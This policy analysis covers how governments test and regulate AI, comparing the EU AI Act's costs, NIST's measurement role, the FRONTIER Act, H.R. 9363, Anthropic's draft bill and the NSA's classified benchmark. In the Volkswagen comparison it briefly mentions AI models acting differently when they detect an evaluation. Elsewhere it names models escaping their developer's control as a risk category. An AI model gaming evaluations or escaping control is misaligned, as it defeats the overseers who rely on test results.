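The most widely cited cost figures for the EU rules are forecasts from 2021, before the Act was final. In its impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. The study behind the assessment estimated that a company with no quality management system would spend another €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it.

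This is mostly a fixed cost, so it is hardest on small firms. If the hiring company has annual revenue of €8 million, setting up the system would take 2.4 to 4.1 percent of it. A competitor with revenue of €300 million would spend about 0.1 percent. The hiring company may pay less if it already has an ISO management system or sound procedures for developing software.

The Act lets small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form for technical documentation. Their maximum fine for breaking most of the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower, while larger companies face whichever is higher. For the hiring company, the maximum would be €240,000. The Texas and Colorado laws should add little to the company's testing costs if it has already prepared for Germany, but it will still need legal advice in each state.

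Little research has examined the effects of standards, so it is harder to tell whether frameworks change what companies do. A New York City law on hiring tools provides some indirect evidence. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated tools to publish an independent bias audit and notify applicants. A few months later, Lucas Wright and colleagues had students check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

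Many of the others may not have been using a tool that the law covers. Employers largely decide whether the law applies to them, so an outsider can't tell an employer that has no such tool from one that is ignoring the law. A voluntary framework is even easier to ignore or to follow only on paper. Marks, who has long worked on technology risk, warns that organisations can become very good at proving they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. A German employer could check for this by asking the hiring company what it changed because of its tests, for example to fix a problem with apprenticeships.

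## Should government standards bodies keep to measurement?

Disputes about the remit of these bodies usually mix the question of which subjects a body should test with the question of what it can do when a developer refuses a test or gets a bad result. These questions can be answered separately, because a body can measure many things without having power over anyone. This arrangement has a better record than its critics suggest, though it is less clear that testing should stay voluntary.

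### The case for measurement alone

Industry groups are the most consistent supporters of a body that measures and advises but doesn't regulate. Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*, praised NIST for a process that could produce "robust, voluntary standards grounded in industry expertise". TechNet, a network of technology executives, liked the freedom to fit tests to particular systems. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by leading AI developers, called rigorous TEVV essential for building trust.

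The strongest version of the argument for keeping to measurement is that a company will show its unreleased models and their weaknesses to a body that can't punish it. Both political parties can also accept the results, because the body takes no position on how much risk is tolerable, which is a decision for elected legislators.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, follows this reasoning closely. It would establish the US centre in law without regulatory or enforcement power. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would also bar federal, state and local governments from regulating a developer using information that the developer gave the centre. The committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0, so a body of this kind can evidently win support from both parties.

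Industry's approval is weaker evidence, since companies have an interest in a body that can't restrain them. NIST's lack of power hasn't kept it out of politics either. The White House told it to remove references to diversity and climate change from the AI RMF, even though the framework is voluntary. Leaving value judgements to Congress also works only if Congress makes them. Until it does, developers mostly decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

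### The case for concentrating on national security

The American and British governments both moved their institutes toward security testing in 2025. The best reason for this is that governments know things that private testers don't. A university can check a hiring tool for bias, but it can't consult classified intelligence about how foreign hackers work or which steps in making a weapon are hardest. If public money for testing is scarce, it makes sense to spend it on work that nobody else can do.

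This argument depends on the security agencies having enough staff for the job. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that CISA, one of three agencies responsible for the classified tests, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. Focusing on models also leaves gaps within security itself. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, Randolph Barr, a corporate security chief, estimates that about two-thirds of AI-related incidents still come from traditional weaknesses, which a pre-release model test might not find.

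Private organisations could test for bias, but they won't necessarily do so. Researchers found few published audits even under New York City's law on hiring tools.

### The case for a broad remit

In a 2025 comment to NIST, Hugging Face argued that evaluation is wider than TEVV and wanted the proposed standard to present TEVV as one approach among several. Another approach is "construct-oriented" measurement, which tests for an underlying ability. For example, an evaluator can reorder the options in a multiple-choice question to see whether the model understands the subject or has memorised the answer. In *NIST AI EO RFI Comments*, Gruetzemacher (2024) had already described TEVV as one of four schools of AI evaluation, alongside others based on red teaming and psychology.

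Hugging Face wrote mainly about methods and praised NIST for not prescribing them. But an evaluator's methods affect which problems they can find. A benchmark of the triage model, for example, wouldn't reveal that nurses had stopped checking low-priority patients. Hugging Face also recommended including affected communities in evaluation teams, because they may notice risks that engineers miss.

The argument for measuring bias is more direct. In a response to the AI Action Plan, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, called bias "a proven, measurable phenomenon" and warned that ignoring it would leave people exposed to unfair systems in healthcare, housing and hiring.

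A standards body can keep to measurement, as NIST did in 2019 when it published tests of 189 face recognition algorithms. Many of them wrongly matched photographs of two different people 10 to 100 times as often for some demographic groups as for others. The gap varied considerably between algorithms, so a police force could use the results to choose one with a smaller gap. NIST didn't need to decide what gap was acceptable, and it had no power to ban the products.

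The US centre has also measured a social effect of AI by counting how often DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. It could use much the same method to look for political or racial bias in American models. Its narrower remit therefore reflects a choice of subject more than a limit on what it can measure.

People disagree about what fairness means. If one group of applicants contains a larger share of qualified people than another, a hiring tool that picks only qualified people will select the two groups at different rates. Equalising the rates would mean choosing some less qualified applicants or rejecting some qualified ones. A measurement body can publish both the selection rates and the error rates, but it still has to decide which to emphasise. A broad remit also gives each new administration more to object to. Neither problem justifies publishing no measures at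 all, though both are good reasons to publish several.

### The case for regulatory power

When testing is voluntary, a government body can test only the models that developers choose to submit, and the least careful developers may have the most reason to refuse. UK AISI faced this problem in September 2026, when Anthropic reportedly left it out of the tests of a new model. Diana Kelley of Noma Security told SecureWorld that without clear thresholds and real consequences, a voluntary process "could look reassuring without materially reducing risk".

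Some legislators would go much further than compulsory testing. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on "superintelligence" and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, H.R. 6356, is narrower, and the Congressional Research Service lists it among bills that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment.

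Legal power doesn't guarantee good tests, as doubts about the EU AI Office's staffing show. A company forced to cooperate may also hand over only what the law specifies. OpenAI voluntarily gave UK AISI confidential material about its safeguards that a legislator might not have thought to ask for.

Custom can sometimes have the effect of a law. According to SecureWorld, companies began cooperating voluntarily with researchers who reported software flaws, and later came under pressure to do so from customers' purchasing rules, insurers and auditors. But such pressure takes time to develop, and it has little effect on a developer that doesn't need those customers or insurers.

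Congress could also require developers to give a testing body access without letting that body punish them. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, works roughly this way. It can subpoena evidence but can only make recommendations. The Federal Aviation Administration decides whether to change the rules. Congress separated the board from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s because the board might have to criticise the department.

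### What the record of car testing shows

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration both measures and regulates car safety. ABC News, comparing it with the US centre, notes that the agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. Manufacturers certify their own cars, but the agency can buy a car, test it and order a recall.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, also runs crash tests, although it has no legal power. In 2012 it introduced a test in which only the front corner of the car hits a barrier. Only 3 of the first 11 cars earned one of the top two ratings, although many such cars had looked safe in other tests. Manufacturers then redesigned their cars.

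Some carmakers redesigned only the side that the institute tested. In 2016 it tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings on the driver's side, and only one did equally well. The institute discovered this other example of Goodhart's law by changing its test.

The Volkswagen emissions scandal shows why both outside testing and legal power matter. The company's diesel cars detected the official laboratory test and polluted much less during it than on the road, much as some AI models behave differently when they detect an evaluation. Regulators missed the problem with their standard test, but researchers at West Virginia University found it by measuring emissions on real roads. The university had no power to force an admission. Volkswagen offered other explanations for more than a year, and admitted the deception in 2015 after regulators threatened not to approve its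 new models.

These cases suggest that one agency can both measure and regulate if outsiders can run their own tests. They are a limited guide to AI, though, because researchers have decades of data on which crash tests predict deaths and no comparable record for AI benchmarks. Anyone with enough money can also buy a car and crash it, but outsiders can test an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access.

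### What Congress is considering

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft released by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in June 2026, covered both the US centre and the regulation of developers. H.R. 9363 now deals with the centre, and a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would give regulatory powers to a new under secretary elsewhere in the Commerce Department. Anthropic has circulated a rival draft.

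| Proposal | Main effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | Puts the US centre into law, with voluntary testing | Approved in committee, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Creates a regulator, compulsory outside assessment and emergency orders | Introduced and sent to two committees, July 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | Compulsory outside evaluation; a court decides whether to block a model | Leaked in October 2026, under revision |
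| Sanders–Casar plan | Bans "superintelligence" and creates a new department | Proposed in September 2026 |

Two more bills, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) and S. 3952 in the Senate, contain provisions on a centre. S. 3952 places the centre under a title on voluntary standards.

H.R. 9363 would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation and let it run classified tests by agreement with developers. Its mandate would cover risks to national and economic security and expire after five years. According to the House Science Committee, members added work on standards for agents and on AI systems that do AI research during committee review. An amendment on child safety assessments was withdrawn, so the bill still focused mostly on national security.

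The FRONTIER Act provides for a much stronger regulator. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the largest developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess their management of catastrophic risk. The requirement would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. The secretary could suspend or restrict the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days at a time on a full one.

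Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), verification organisations would do more than measure. The bill defines acceptable risk mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is likely to speed up drug discovery but has a one in 10,000 chance of helping to cause a disaster. Testing might improve the estimate of that chance, but it can't determine how many new drugs would justify the risk. The bill would leave much of that judgement to private verification organisations, under minimum rules written by the new under secretary.

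If both bills passed, they could also conflict. If a developer voluntarily gave the centre internal records that revealed an imminent danger, H.R. 9363 would prevent the commerce secretary from using them to regulate the developer, even though an emergency order might depend on them. It is unclear whether the centre's own test results would count as information from the developer. Congress could resolve the conflict by adding an exception for imminent catastrophic risk.

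OpenAI supports a proposal to require independent audits of AI models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. So the industry is not united behind purely voluntary testing.

### Anthropic's draft and its critics

Anthropic's draft has a similar threshold for blocking a model: a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

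Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, identifies two major weaknesses in the draft bill. First, evaluators could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the cheapest and easiest audit. Second, the Commerce Department couldn't block a model itself. It would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's view or the evaluators'. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer and its users, but the draft doesn't require it to consider the harm of allowing the release.

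One argument for involving a judge is that a court could prevent an administration from using safety as an excuse to punish a company. In June, the government restricted two of Anthropic's models on grounds that the company disputed. But the FRONTIER Act also provides for judicial review, after the secretary has acted. In an emergency, it matters a great deal whether review comes before or after the government acts.

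Hashim considers the draft's provisions on security, escaped models and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's. Anthropic has called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it will revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

### Can one body write a test and judge by it?

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA helps develop the classified test of hacking ability, and its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Mingyan (Iris) Liu criticised this double role in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* in October 2026. An agency that checks its own work may not notice when it has delayed a harmless model or failed to identify a dangerous one. Developers also have less reason to take part if they can't tell whether the agency treats every company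 alike.

The FAS proposal would give the testing to federally funded research and development centres. These are non-profit or university-run institutions that work mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The process would have five steps:

1. The agencies named in the order write the classified benchmark.
2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Defense Department assigns it to a research centre.
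3. The centre tests the model in an isolated environment and keeps full records.
4. It reports whether the model exceeds the threshold, doesn't exceed it, or is "undetermined".
5. The NSA director makes the final decision.

The "undetermined" option is useful because a short test often can't settle a borderline case. Suppose a benchmark has 40 tasks, and a model that solves at least 20 is covered. A model with a true success rate of 45 percent would solve at least 20 about 32 percent of the time, while one with a true rate of 55 percent would solve fewer than 20 about 21 percent of the time.

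The proposal is based partly on FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors test a service and officials decide whether to accept the risk. In FedRAMP, the cloud company usually hires the assessors. The proposed assessors would be more independent, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work.

The testing centres would be less independent of the NSA. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would pay for the tests, and the NSA itself sponsors one of the four suggested centres, at the Institute for Defense Analyses. The proposal would separate testing from the final decision, but the NSA would still make that decision and help write the benchmark. If the benchmark omitted an important kind of attack, the assessors might apply it perfectly and still clear a dangerous model. Asking them to report weaknesses in the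 benchmark too would help. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that the centres are "not perfectly insulated", but its proposal would still improve on the order.

The different plans give the main jobs to different people:

| Plan | Who tests | Who hires the tester | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Not specified | Government | NSA director, on whether a model is covered |
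| FAS proposal | Federal research centres | Defense Department | NSA director, on whether a model is covered |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed organisations | Developer | Commerce secretary, on restricting a model |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators | Developer, in at least some cases | Federal court, on blocking a model |

Financial auditing has long had the problem that auditors depend on the companies they audit. After Enron collapsed, Congress set up a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of public companies, but companies still pay those auditors. The licensing rules in the FRONTIER Act resemble this solution. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the act a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time, since evaluators can't reconstruct missing logs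 after an incident.

### Can a secret benchmark be a standard?

A classified benchmark isn't a voluntary consensus standard, because outsiders can't help write it or appeal it. In a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, made the practical objection that a developer can decline to give the government access but "can't decline the label."

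The label alone doesn't require a developer to do anything under the order. It could still affect how customers, insurers or other agencies treat a model, and the developer would have no obvious way to challenge the label.

Keeping tests secret has advantages. Hugging Face cites analyses in which about 3 percent of benchmark questions could be retrieved directly from public sources, and performance fell by 15 percent without this leakage. A public test of how to attack a power grid could also help attackers.

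But secrecy makes errors harder to find. When Japan's AI Safety Institute badly underrated GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench because of the settings it used, outsiders knew the benchmark, and other evaluators had published scores that made the result look odd. If an agency made the same mistake on a classified test, it might clear a dangerous model without anyone noticing.

Most professional exam boards keep their questions secret but publish the syllabus and the pass mark. The NSA could likewise publish the types of skill it tests, the scoring rules and some retired questions, and give each developer its own result. Assessors with security clearance could check the rest. Tests run this way would be a reasonable way to decide which models need closer attention, but a legal ban on a model should require evidence that the developer, or at least a judge, can examine.

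Who gets early access to covered models is also secret under the order. The FAS proposes that NIST publish criteria for these "trusted partners", including good security and an important role in critical infrastructure. CISA's earlier partnership with companies had no clear membership criteria, and CISA's own advisers asked it to be more open about them. But another suggested criterion, that a partner's commercial advantage should match the public benefit, would involve NIST in judgements about the market, which supporters of a measurement-only body want it to avoid.

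### Does closeness to the White House help?

Critics of the centre's reported link to a White House office fear interference, while supporters hope it will bring the centre influence and money. Neither side has much evidence yet, because the arrangement is new and the centre's silence about American models began before it.

Senators already treat the White House as an important place to raise these matters. Cantwell, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, addressed their concerns about AI safety to the president's science adviser and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs a White House task force on superintelligence (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*).

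H.R. 9363 would give the centre a formal way to influence policy. The White House would have to include the centre's director in interagency discussions of AI policy, and the director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. Congress can oversee written advice sent through a known channel more easily than informal requests.

The protection against pressure is weaker. The director would have no fixed term and could choose whether to publish an evaluation. Information from developers would stay confidential unless they agreed to release it. A centre could therefore publish nothing about American models and still comply with the law.

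A fixed publication schedule would help, because officials would have to explain a missing report. US statistical agencies already announce release dates for major economic figures. A schedule doesn't protect the people in charge. In August 2025 the president fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report, though the report was already public by then.

### What can a small budget pay for?

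The centre receives up to $10 million a year. H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would let the centre hire up to 15 technical experts under special pay rules.

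The Federation of American Scientists estimates that security testing would cost roughly $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year afterwards, for an initial 15 to 30 evaluations a year. After the first year, each evaluation would cost about $0.7 million to $3.3 million. At that price, the centre's whole budget would pay for 3 to 15 evaluations.

The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so its evaluations must be much cheaper on average. They may also be less thorough, and many didn't need classified facilities. The FAS cites the centre's small budget as a reason to use other assessors, but the FAS's plan would cost at least twice that budget every year. The same money could expand the centre instead. The FAS's other reason, that the order keeps authority with security agencies, is harder to overcome.

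Covering more subjects need not cost nearly as much. The centre tested DeepSeek's models for political narratives with 190 questions. A fixed set of a few thousand questions, run on the ten most popular models each year, could reveal some differences in how they treat different groups. Finding out whether those differences harm people in real workplaces and hospitals would be the expensive part, but a small body could publish a method and let others do the studies.

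The rest of NIST may be better placed than the centre to do such work. An existing law already requires NIST to support standards for bias testing, and H.R. 9363 would require the centre to avoid unnecessarily duplicating NIST's work under that law.
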